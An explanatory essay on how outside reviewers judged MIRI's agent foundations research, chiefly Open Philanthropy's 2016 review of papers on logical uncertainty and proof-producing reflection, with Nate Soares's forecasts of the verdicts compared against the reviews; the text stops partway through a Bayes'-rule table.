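# How outside researchers evaluate the output of agent foundations research

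## Agent foundations research and the questions its evaluators ask

Agent foundations is a small branch of AI safety research. Its researchers try to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. An "agent" is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person or a future AI system. The researchers hope that understanding such reasoning in general would help people build advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did most of the early work.

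One problem in agent foundations research is what probability a reasoner should give, before computing the digit, to the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the answer most people would, about one in ten, the same as for any other digit. The digit isn't random, because the definition of pi already settles whether it is a 7, but nobody has the computing power to find out.

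Ordinary probability theory cannot assign a probability of one in ten to the claim that an uncomputed digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If the digit is a 7, the claim follows from any other truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B, so a perfect user of probability theory must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning forces the probability down to zero. The theory can represent ignorance about the world, such as how a coin fell, but not ignorance about what one's own knowledge implies. Researchers call the second kind logical uncertainty, and any reasoner with limited computing time has plenty of it.

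MIRI's answer in 2016 was logical induction, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. Traders who use any reasonably fast strategy may buy and sell at these prices while a slow process produces proofs. Logical induction requires that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If a reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, and sevens turn up a tenth of the time, a trader can profit without end by selling at 30 cents every time. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm and prove that it meets the requirement, but they call it "ultimately impractical"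 because it wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### The problem areas and the people

Logical uncertainty is one of four topics that MIRI grouped under the name "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), the core of the research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. (The agenda also covered AI systems that accept correction, and ways of specifying human values, which fall outside HRAD.) The other three HRAD topics are these:

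- Decision theory asks what makes an action the best one available. Let a program play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself: each player gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if both cooperate. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends betrayal, although the two programs can only ever make the same move.
- Reflection, or "Vingean reflection" in MIRI's papers, asks how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself. It cannot work out every choice the successor will make, or the successor would not be smarter. And theorems going back to Kurt Gödel block the natural shortcut, "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound".
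- World-modelling asks how a reasoner can learn about a world that contains the reasoner. Ray Solomonoff's ideal theory of prediction, from 1964, puts the predictor outside the world and connects the two only by a stream of observations.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later reorganised these topics around the fact that a real agent is a physical object, and added the problem that the agent's own parts may work against each other.

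Soares and Fallenstein use chess to argue for studying ideal reasoners that nobody could run. Edgar Allan Poe reasoned in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who know about it understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. MIRI wanted an equivalent description of ideal reasoning for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system.

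MIRI was founded in 2000 under another name and turned to full-time technical research in 2013, but it no longer leads the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a count of staff at safety organisations, lists ten people for MIRI's agent foundations work and says the work ended in 2024. The three active groups in the same category are Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one, out of about 620 people in technical safety work. These are estimates from the organisations' websites, and they omit independent researchers. Other sources suggest the field is larger than eight people but still tiny. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names eight researchers as examples under agent foundations and puts neighbouring theoretical programmes at ten people or fewer each. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*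 invited applications for a five-day conference in March 2026, the third in its series, with room for about 35 people.

### Why the work is hard to judge

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder of early AI safety research, described part of the difficulty of evaluating MIRI's work in a 2016 grant write-up. MIRI was outside mainstream academia and its work often fit no academic subfield, so few people had the right background to assess it. A paper on logical uncertainty, for example, draws on mathematical logic, probability and the theory of computation, but is motivated by concerns about future AI.

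Agent foundations has no benchmark, unlike much machine-learning research, where anyone can compare results on a fixed set of tasks. Its researchers also mostly don't run experiments. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025) describes a working life of reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. The powerful agents that the theory is about do not exist yet, and in Altair's view the AI models of 2025 did not show the relevant behaviour, so there was nothing useful to experiment on. Altair cites Alan Turing, whose theory of computation owed little to experiments, as a precedent.

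A commenter who does not work on AI safety replied that people and current AI models are both agents to some degree, and that the models are easy to test. If a theory of agency makes no predictions about people or current models, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous system. Computation may also have been a lucky case, since many intuitive ideas have never received a neat formal theory. Turing's example shows that work of this kind can succeed, but it is much less help in judging, partway through, whether a particular attempt is succeeding.

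Even a proved theorem can leave open whether it solves the original problem. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that for logical uncertainty "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers instead list properties that a good reasoner should have and check proposals against the list, so one can accept every proof and still dispute the list. When Yuan explained the logical induction result on a mathematics blog, David Corfield, who has written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, pointed out that nobody can direct the algorithm at a chosen conjecture. He was interested in how mathematicians arrive at reasoned belief in a conjecture, above all by analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, replied that a logical inductor will eventually exploit any analogy that a fast algorithm can turn into predictions. Neither disputed the theorem,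 but they wanted different things from a theory of mathematical belief.

### Four separate questions

People who ask whether agent foundations research is "any good" may be asking any of four things:

1. Is the mathematics right, and was it hard to do? A specialist can often tell from the paper alone.
2. Has the agenda advanced? Here the judge has to know the open problems, and whether the result brings a solution closer or only settles something nearby.
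3. Would success reduce the risk from AI? The answer rests on a forecast of what advanced AI systems will be like.
4. Is another dollar well spent? That depends on what else the money could buy, and on whether anyone else would pay.

Research can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. In 2016, Open Philanthropy assessed the relevance and progress of MIRI's research separately, then gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research, partly because so few others were working on the problem.

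A single paper can split in the same way. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar published a method for letting a formal logic reason about its own proofs. For example, software might install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version would then do the same. Gödel showed that a powerful logic cannot prove its own consistency, so the software cannot simply prove that a successor using the same logic is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by assuming that a certain number of enormous sets exist, with each level of checking using up one of them. Anything provable in the inner copy of the logic with n such sets is then true in the outer logic, provided that n + 1 exist. They built a working prototype in HOL, a logic that computer proof checkers use.

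Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes three people's assessments of the paper. The external reviewer, an academic with the relevant expertise, thought that about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. As far as the reviewer knew, no one had previously built such a tower of self-reasoning, to any chosen height, in a general-purpose logic. The reviewer also noted that the work lacked a worked example of self-updating software and, apparently, a program inside the logic to check the proofs.

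The two internal reviewers, AI researchers advising the funder, also thought well of the result. One called it a meaningful step forward, and the other thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But both doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because they expected advanced AI to reason by rules of thumb or probabilities, with logic as an occasional tool, rather than by proving theorems about its successors. One rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, and the other rated it less promising than usual. MIRI replied that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and that MIRI used logic to study a difficulty any general intelligence would face, that of having to act without time to work everything out.

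The paper did well as mathematics and made some progress on its agenda, but there was serious doubt about its relevance. Nobody in this small group of reviewers assessed both the mathematics and its use. Both internal reviewers said they weren't competent to judge the technical quality, and the external reviewer's form had a question about how much the result mattered for good reasoning under limited deduction, but none about the risk from AI.

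### Judging a field before it has standards

MIRI's defenders explain such disagreement by saying that the field is "pre-paradigm", meaning that researchers do not yet agree on which problems matter or what would count as solving them. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Anna Salamon applied it to AI safety in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016). She disclosed that she sat on MIRI's board and had worked there from 2008 to 2012.

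In Salamon's account, research starts as an inarticulate glimmer in one person's mind. It may then become a half-verbal intuition that the person can share with a few like-minded colleagues. The third stage is work that many in the field read and find interesting, without agreeing on its value. The last is clear work that the whole field recognises as valuable. Much is lost at each step because it was a mirage. On Salamon's reading of Kuhn, nothing in a pre-paradigm field reaches the last stage, and in 2016 Salamon thought this was true of all AI safety work, including MIRI's.

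If that is right, divided reviews are weak evidence against a piece of research. They are also weak evidence for it, because research that only appears to make progress divides reviewers too. Salamon concluded that outside evaluations are unreliable in such a field, so researchers should have secure funding and should not shape their work to please evaluators. The argument is reasonable, but it is also the one that best suits an organisation whose work outsiders find hard to follow.

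Cotton-Barratt, an outside donor, agreed with much of this but still argued for clarity. The two came to agree that researchers should explain the work they are already doing, but both had doubts about choosing research because it will be easy to explain. Cotton-Barratt suspected that MIRI explained too little. He wanted its papers to separate the reasons for a formal definition from the mathematics built on it, and to give the true reason even when that was a "slightly incoherent intuition". An outsider can check whether a paper does this without first deciding whether the agenda is correct.

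Another participant in the discussion had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory and promised to write up one of its ideas. The participant could easily describe the idea at a party but never managed to write it up, and much of what MIRI knew seemed to be similar unwritten folklore. If the researchers share their reasoning through conversation, the people who understand it best will be those who have spent time with them, which makes it harder to find independent judges.

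Many of the "outsiders" are outside only in the sense that MIRI did not employ them. Cotton-Barratt based his views on about three years of conversations with MIRI researchers and knew several of the staff. A second donor who wrote in support was a former MIRI executive who worked at Open Philanthropy but had no part in the grant decision. Paul Christiano, one of the funder's technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for recent papers partly to keep his joint work out of the review. He had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most favourable to MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, but it could also come from sympathy with former collaborators.

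Academics with no such ties are scarce, and they start out unfamiliar with the work. Open Philanthropy could find only one for the paper on self-checking proofs.

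## The expert review commissioned by Open Philanthropy in 2016

Open Philanthropy had more success finding reviewers for MIRI's other papers. In 2016 it recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers, and asked four AI researchers who already advised it to write reviews as well. Nine of these reviews are public. They cover three papers, and most are unfavourable.

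### How the review worked

MIRI selected five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy and sent them to Open Philanthropy. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to judge whether one more hire would make a valuable contribution.

All five results belong to highly reliable agent design. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) dealt with reflection, and the other four results dealt with logical uncertainty. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) each addressed one half of that problem. The fourth result was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and the fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

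| Work | External reviews | Internal reviews | Public reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection for HOL | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inductive Coherence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The four advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the first four works. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so no external reviewer saw it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation in person and wrote the two internal reviews. Open Philanthropy recruited eight people, but the external column adds up to seven, and Open Philanthropy doesn't account for the eighth in its write-up.

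Open Philanthropy published all the external reviews of the three finished papers without the reviewers' names. Three of the four advisers let it publish their internal reviews in the same way, so one internal review is missing for each of the two finished papers on logical uncertainty.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, above all its relevance to safer AI, and talked with MIRI staff many times. At the end, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Nick Beckstead (who led the investigation), and Holden Karnofsky (the funder's executive director). Some of the advisers had already exchanged views before that meeting. One adviser added a passage to a public review "after discussing with other reviewers", so the internal reviews are not fully independent.

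### What the two groups had to judge

Beckstead explained in an email to MIRI how external reviewers and advisers would divide the work. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director and a co-author of both finished papers on logical uncertainty, reprinted the email in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", meaning reasoning by someone who lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what they know. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was any good, and then how useful further work of the same kind would be in addressing the risk from AI.

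The external form started with a summary and a question about who else was working on similar problems. The next questions were about technical quality, including how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. Open Philanthropy suggested a scale for the answer, from progress a graduate student could match in about a month to progress only a few people in the field could match in six months. The last questions were about significance, with a link to a MIRI blog post for the motivation, and about whether others could understand the paper and build on it.

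On the advisers' form, comments about novelty and difficulty were optional, and the relevance questions were headed "most important". An adviser could therefore give a paper a low rating even if they thought it solved its problem. Advisers first had to state MIRI's case for the work. Then they had to say whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, how much the paper did to address it, and whether some other approach would do better. They also had to imagine how the work might turn out to matter, or not matter, for future machine-learning systems. Finally, they compared it with other approaches to safe AI.

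### Proof-producing reflection for HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar use two copies of HOL to let a logic rely on its own proofs. The outer copy is the logic itself, running in a proof checker, and the inner copy is a formal description of HOL written in the outer one. They aim for a rule of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

Kumar and others had already shown that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL, that is, under every interpretation of its symbols that fits the axioms. This isn't enough to show that such a statement is true outside, because the symbols might mean something different in a given model. So Fallenstein and Kumar construct a model in which the inner symbols mean what they mean outside. If φ has an inner proof, it is true in this model and therefore outside as well.

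To get the enormous set that holds the copy, Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" exists. This is an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by merging a smaller number of smaller sets. HOL can't prove that one exists, but the assumption is common in set theory.

One such cardinal pays for one round of trust. The paper's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that approves replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it lets in, behave safely for t updates. The argument then runs as follows:

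1. The running version, v₀, accepts a new version v only if v comes with a proof that, for every t, a chain of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v).
2. Reflection turns the existence of that proof into a fact, at the price of one more cardinal. For every t, a chain of t + 1 implies Safe(t, v).
3. If everything v₀ lets in is safe for t updates, then v₀ is safe for t + 1, provided that someone has verified the rest of v₀.
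4. So a chain of t + 1 implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

The extra cardinal and the extra update cancel, so the guarantee for v₀ has the same form as the one v₀ required of v. This means v can apply the same rule to its own successor. Trusting the system through any number of updates requires assuming chains of every finite length.

The new part of this work was the implementation, since much of the idea was older. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein thought that researchers who did only the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering would be hard. Writing the code revealed problems that the theory had not, mostly caused by the way HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object.

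The external reviewer called the result an important milestone and the paper "exceptionally well-written". The reviewer thought any of the 20 or so people with the right background could finish the programming in well under a year, though the design decisions were harder to predict. The reviewer did not credit Fallenstein and Kumar with the stack of cardinals, which specialists already knew as folklore and Bruno Barras, a French researcher, had used in another proof assistant. The new steps were the link with self-updating software and the working machinery. Because nobody knew whether the method would work at scale, the reviewer wanted the next project to be a case study that would impress software developers who had never used a proof assistant. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up was going slowly because HOL itself needed work.

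One of the two advisers who doubted that the problem would arise in practice shared the view Christiano takes in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an Arbital essay on self-modifying agents. The adviser reasoned that people trust their own thinking based on how well it has served them, and that an AI system that works with probabilities could do the same. The adviser also expected that people would train advanced systems to reason well and then test them, without understanding the reasoning well enough to prove much about it. But the adviser warned that anyone who found the matter clear-cut had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. The adviser thought the paper's assumptions were somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety proposals, but that if they held, the case for its relevance was considerably stronger.

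The other adviser thought there were easier ways to avoid the problem, even for an AI that did reason by proving theorems. Its designers could pick a large number of generations and add enough axioms to cover them, or they could let it improve its parts one at a time, as long as each part kept certain weak properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried the modular idea and found that it didn't help. He said that fixing the number of generations works "in a sense", but that MIRI had no plan to build such an agent and wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning break down when they refer to themselves. The adviser's practical point still holds after this answer, but whether the breakdown is informative about real AI systems remains in dispute.

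### Inductive Coherence

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) describes two things a good reasoner should do with claims it has not yet settled. First, it should respect logical relations. A program can't output a number that is both odd and even, so the probability that the output is odd and the probability that it is even should sum to at most 1, even if nobody has run the program. Second, it should respect frequencies, and assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7. MIRI had found a separate method for each and was struggling to combine them. *Inductive Coherence* is about logical relations.

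Logicians call an assignment of probabilities coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up. No computer can produce a coherent assignment for a theory as rich as arithmetic. Abram Demski, a co-author, had earlier proposed programs that approach one over time. Such a program gives a sentence φ the probability Mₙ(φ) at stage n. But it could set Mₙ(φ) to any number until it found a proof of φ, then jump to 1, and still count as approaching coherence.

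Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set conditions on whole lists of sentences. Suppose a fast program can write out three lists, φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ, and at each position exactly one of the three sentences is provably true. The main condition is that

Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1 as n grows.

The probability of a contradiction must also go to 0, and the probabilities along any such list must converge if each sentence implies the next.

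The main condition is stronger than it looks. If every φₙ is a theorem and the other two lists repeat a contradiction, exactly one sentence in each trio is true, so the three probabilities must approach a total of 1. The contradiction's probability approaches 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. The program therefore has to assign high probability to the nth theorem by about stage n, even if the shortest proofs grow too fast for it to find them by then.

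Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the conditions. It draws random programs, treats their output as claims about mathematics, and discards any claim that a proof of limited length shows to contradict the axioms or earlier claims. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is among the claims that remain.

Neither external reviewer found an error. One, who disclosed that they were working on a neighbouring topic, thought that the theorems seemed correct but that the definition lacked a justification. The definition sets a condition on how probabilities behave along a list in which each sentence implies the next. The paper partly justifies this condition by using it to prove that probabilities go to zero along a list of mutually exclusive sentences, but it doesn't explain why a real decision maker would need the condition, which was the reviewer's complaint.

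The same reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential in n, and guessed that any alternative would be about as slow. A doubly exponential number such as 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits at n = 10. This didn't trouble Soares, who saw a computable algorithm as progress because earlier theories of ideal induction couldn't be computed at all.

Another objection is harder to answer in that way. Someone who has to act now will stop the program early, and will want to know how close its current answer is to its final one. The reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm can compute this. If so, even a person with an enormous computer would not know when to stop. The reviewer also doubted that the final probabilities mean anything useful for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. After a quick look at two or three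 other MIRI papers, the reviewer had much the same reaction, and concluded that their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was nevertheless enthusiastic about the general area.

The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought others might reasonably disagree. This reviewer took the goal to be a theory that gives the distant digit of pi about a one-in-ten chance of being a 7 and makes the ten digits' probabilities sum to 1. The paper gets halfway to that goal, because Garrabrant and colleagues concede that they have no reason to expect the one-in-ten probability. The reviewer also wanted natural examples where the new algorithm does well and older ones fail. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Demski's earlier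 method treats these axioms as independent, so it gives probability zero to all of them being true together, and a reasoner that starts from it can't take ordinary arithmetic as given.

The one public internal review is the most interesting of the three, because the adviser took the safety question seriously and remained doubtful. The adviser agreed that bad reasoning in a powerful system could be extremely dangerous, and that it is natural to study reasoning in a simplified setting. But the adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves sensibly when it thinks for a fixed time, and the paper is about becoming perfect eventually. An inductively coherent system may be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. A system that misses some pattern can still be perfectly safe if it stays suitably unsure.

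For contrast, the adviser described work on Q-learning, a common method for training AI systems by reward. Researchers had noticed that it consistently overestimates how good a situation is, devised a variant that corrects the bias, and then showed that the variant improved modern systems. The adviser also thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would be better to study. It estimates the chance of winning from each position, and if it can move from one position to a winning one, it should count the first as winning too. The adviser expected it to be easy to prove stronger results about this kind of consistency than any in *Inductive Coherence*. Soares agreed that such work was worth doing, and said that machine-learning researchers would do it without MIRI.

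The adviser placed the paper between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result.

### Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays

The third paper is about frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a learner that watches small computations finish and must predict much larger ones. The larger the computation, the longer the learner waits to find out whether it was right, and the delays grow without limit. They mostly study random events instead of actual computations, so that there is a correct probability for the learner to aim at.

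Learning theorists usually score a forecaster by its regret, which is its total error minus that of the best rival in hindsight. A good forecaster's average regret should shrink to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues use coin flips to show that long delays in feedback can make this measure misleading. Everyone predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on, and nobody sees how a coin landed until all the predictions about it are in. The right prediction is always 50%, which has a squared error of 1/4 each time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. The latest coin accounts for more than nine tenths of all the predictions made so far, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average error is below 1/10, while the sensible forecaster's is still 1/4. If a second gambler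 always predicts tails, one of the two gamblers has a lower average error than the sensible forecaster after every coin.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that each outcome is known before the next prediction is made. This limits a gambler to one bet per coin, so the gambler loses in the long run. EvOp copies whichever forecaster has the best worst-case score against its rivals. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some forecaster gives the correct probabilities on part of the sequence, EvOp's performance on that part converges to that forecaster's. They prove nothing for the case where the best forecaster is good but imperfect. They also give bounds on how long convergence takes, but write that calling these bounds weak "is an understatement".

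One external reviewer checked the proof and could not confirm it. The argument compares two forecasters step by step, and it requires the luck in each step to average out to zero given what the learner knows at that point. As the reviewer read it, the proof also assumes knowledge of how long the sequence of comparisons will be, which depends on later events. It also puts a random quantity into an inequality that holds only for fixed numbers. Both problems occur in a lemma that the main theorem depends on. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares admitted that it was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The revised version sums over fixed values of the random quantity, much as the reviewer had suggested.

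The two external reviewers agreed that the paper added little, but they disagreed about a good deal else:

- On novelty, one knew of earlier work that already covered some unbounded delays. The other believed that this was the only paper to consider them.
- On difficulty, one thought that an expert such as a postdoc would need a couple of weeks for the results and a month or two for a correct write-up. The other gave a competent graduate student "a day or two".
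- On the claim that no forecaster's average regret can shrink to zero, one called it trivial, though new in print. The other was not convinced that it was true.

The last disagreement seems to be about the order of two steps. If one averages over all possible outcomes of the coin flips and then looks for a rival that beats the sensible forecaster, there is none, because each gambler's average error is 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues instead pick the best rival after each run of flips and then average, and under that definition the regret never goes away.

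The reviewer who checked the proof asked why the paper leaves out the simplest standard method, which is to average all the forecasters and give more weight to those with a better record. Soares replied that this method fails in the coin example because, after a long run of heads, it puts nearly all its weight on the gambler. The same reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power to answer a question that arises only because computing power is limited.

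The adviser who reviewed the paper objected to its main assumption, that some available forecaster is already correct. This amounts to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones. Given that, one can unsurprisingly learn from the short ones, and the hard part of logical uncertainty remains unsolved. The adviser did think the general subject was worth someone's time. One way to avoid having the wrong model of the world is to consider an enormous range of models, such as all programs up to some great length. The remaining errors then come mostly from lacking the computing power to search them, and a theory of logical uncertainty might help limit those errors. The verdict on the paper itself was again "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance".

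Soares agreed with nearly everything in the harsher external review and wrote that neither paper on logical uncertainty was particularly compelling on its own. MIRI cared about the two papers together, and he had counted them as a single result. Attempts to combine their methods had led to logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published that September. The external reviewers had not seen that work when they judged the two papers.

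### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It did not review MIRI's newer machine-learning agenda, on which there was hardly any work to read.

Open Philanthropy wrote that both kinds of reviewers found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception, and Kosoy's draft got "very mixed reviews", which are not public. The published reviews fit this summary but give little evidence about how difficult the work was. Neither external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* estimated how hard it would be to reproduce, and the two estimates for the paper on delayed feedback were far apart.

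The funder also asked its advisers how much work the whole set represented, and summed up their conversation by comparing the output to that of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years. The advisers stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time.

The comparison is a rough impression from one discussion, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper that only about 20 people could have started. That paper is also weak evidence about MIRI's own staff, because Kumar was a researcher at Cambridge with an associate position at MIRI, and Soares wrote that MIRI had picked the paper mainly for Kumar's part of the work.

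The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to reach. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Even so, Open Philanthropy called its view of the work's relevance "particularly tentative". It was not confident that it fully understood the research, and some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if someone pursued them effectively.

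Before the reviews began, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. Open Philanthropy reported this prediction with its findings and wrote that it had seen no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

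## How much the commissioned reviews can show

Before Open Philanthropy sent the papers out, Nick Beckstead asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would think, and which of their opinions a funder should take seriously. Nate Soares emailed back probabilities and later published the email alongside his comments on the reviews, so anyone can compare his predictions with what the reviewers wrote. The comparison matters because MIRI's main defence against the reviews was itself a prediction that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made progress.

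### What Soares predicted

Soares sorted the possible verdicts into "good", "meh" and "bad". He warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers and would probably change them if he did. These were his forecasts for the external reviewers:

| Work | Good | Meh | Bad | What the external reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-producing reflection for HOL | 10% | 65% | 25% | One review, clearly favourable |
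| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | One lukewarm review, one more critical |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two unfavourable reviews |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Two reviews, not public |

For the five public external reviews, these percentages add up to 0.66 expected "good" verdicts, about three "meh" and 1.35 "bad". The reviewers gave one clearly good verdict and two or three bad ones, depending on how one reads the more critical review of *Inductive Coherence*. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it said the reviews were "generally negative" and mostly in line with the forecasts. That fairly describes their overall tone, but five reviews are too few to test the percentages more closely.

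Soares's predictions were less accurate for individual papers. The HOL paper got the favourable review, though he had given it only a 10% chance of a "good". He expected most readers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as an attempt at something Gödel had proved impossible. He seems to have pictured a more typical computer scientist, but Open Philanthropy had searched for someone with the right background, and a person who knows proof assistants well was unlikely to make that mistake.

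Soares's description of the likely reviews of *Inductive Coherence* was more accurate than his numerical predictions. He thought most reviewers would find the paper well written and correct, but wouldn't see whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or what use it had. One external reviewer gave five reasons to doubt that the model was useful, but said the paper was clear and the theorems seemed correct. The other could not judge how hard the results were to get. Soares also predicted that a few reviewers would focus on a pet complaint such as missing citations. Both external reviewers named literature that the paper had left out, but neither emphasized it.

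Soares's clearest wrong prediction was about *Asymptotic Convergence*. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, typos aside. One external reviewer then reported that the proofs did not establish the result, and the other was not convinced that all the arguments were rigorous. Jessica Taylor published clarifications that supplied the two missing steps the first reviewer had asked about, so Soares was apparently right that the theorem holds, but the paper had not fully proved it. The reviewer had found a real gap that MIRI missed, and did not need a long conversation about AI risk to do so. Soares did correctly predict another complaint, that the paper ignored obvious simplifications from the theory of online learning. He thought this complaint would be accurate but irrelevant, because the simplifications would break the link with logical uncertainty.

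He also forecast the advisers' ratings. For *Inductive Coherence*, he gave a 45% chance of a "good" rating for progress on MIRI's own agenda, but only a 20% chance of one for importance to AI risk. He expected every adviser except Paul Christiano to feel unsure, because they wouldn't really understand why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty.

The reviews that Open Philanthropy published support this. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* didn't answer the question about how MIRI connected the paper to AI risk, and noted elsewhere on the form that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post explained the connection. The adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence* wasn't sure which obstacle MIRI had in mind and offered several guesses. Soares replied that one of them, about AI systems that rewrite themselves, was plausible but not high on his list. He accepted another, that better-understood methods are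 likely to be safer, and added a reason of his own: an AI system that chooses an action is looking for the input that makes some enormous function large, and it has to do so without running the function in full.

Both advisers therefore rated the work's relevance against a case they had to partly reconstruct, which makes their low ratings weaker evidence. But MIRI could have written the case down before the review, and the advisers are hardly to blame for its absence.

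### Would good work have received the same reviews?

Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's explanation that reviewers needed much more discussion than they had time for. If so, we can learn little about the work from a lukewarm review.

Suppose a donor starts out 30% confident that MIRI has made substantial progress. Soares believed that it had, so his forecast for *Inductive Coherence* can represent the reviews that good work would get. The 30% and the column for work without progress are invented.

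| Verdict of one reviewer | Chance if there was progress | Chance if there was none | Donor's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 5% | 63% |
| Meh | 60% | 70% | 27% |
| Bad | 20% | 25% | 26% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For "meh", the calculation is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.67 ≈ 27%.

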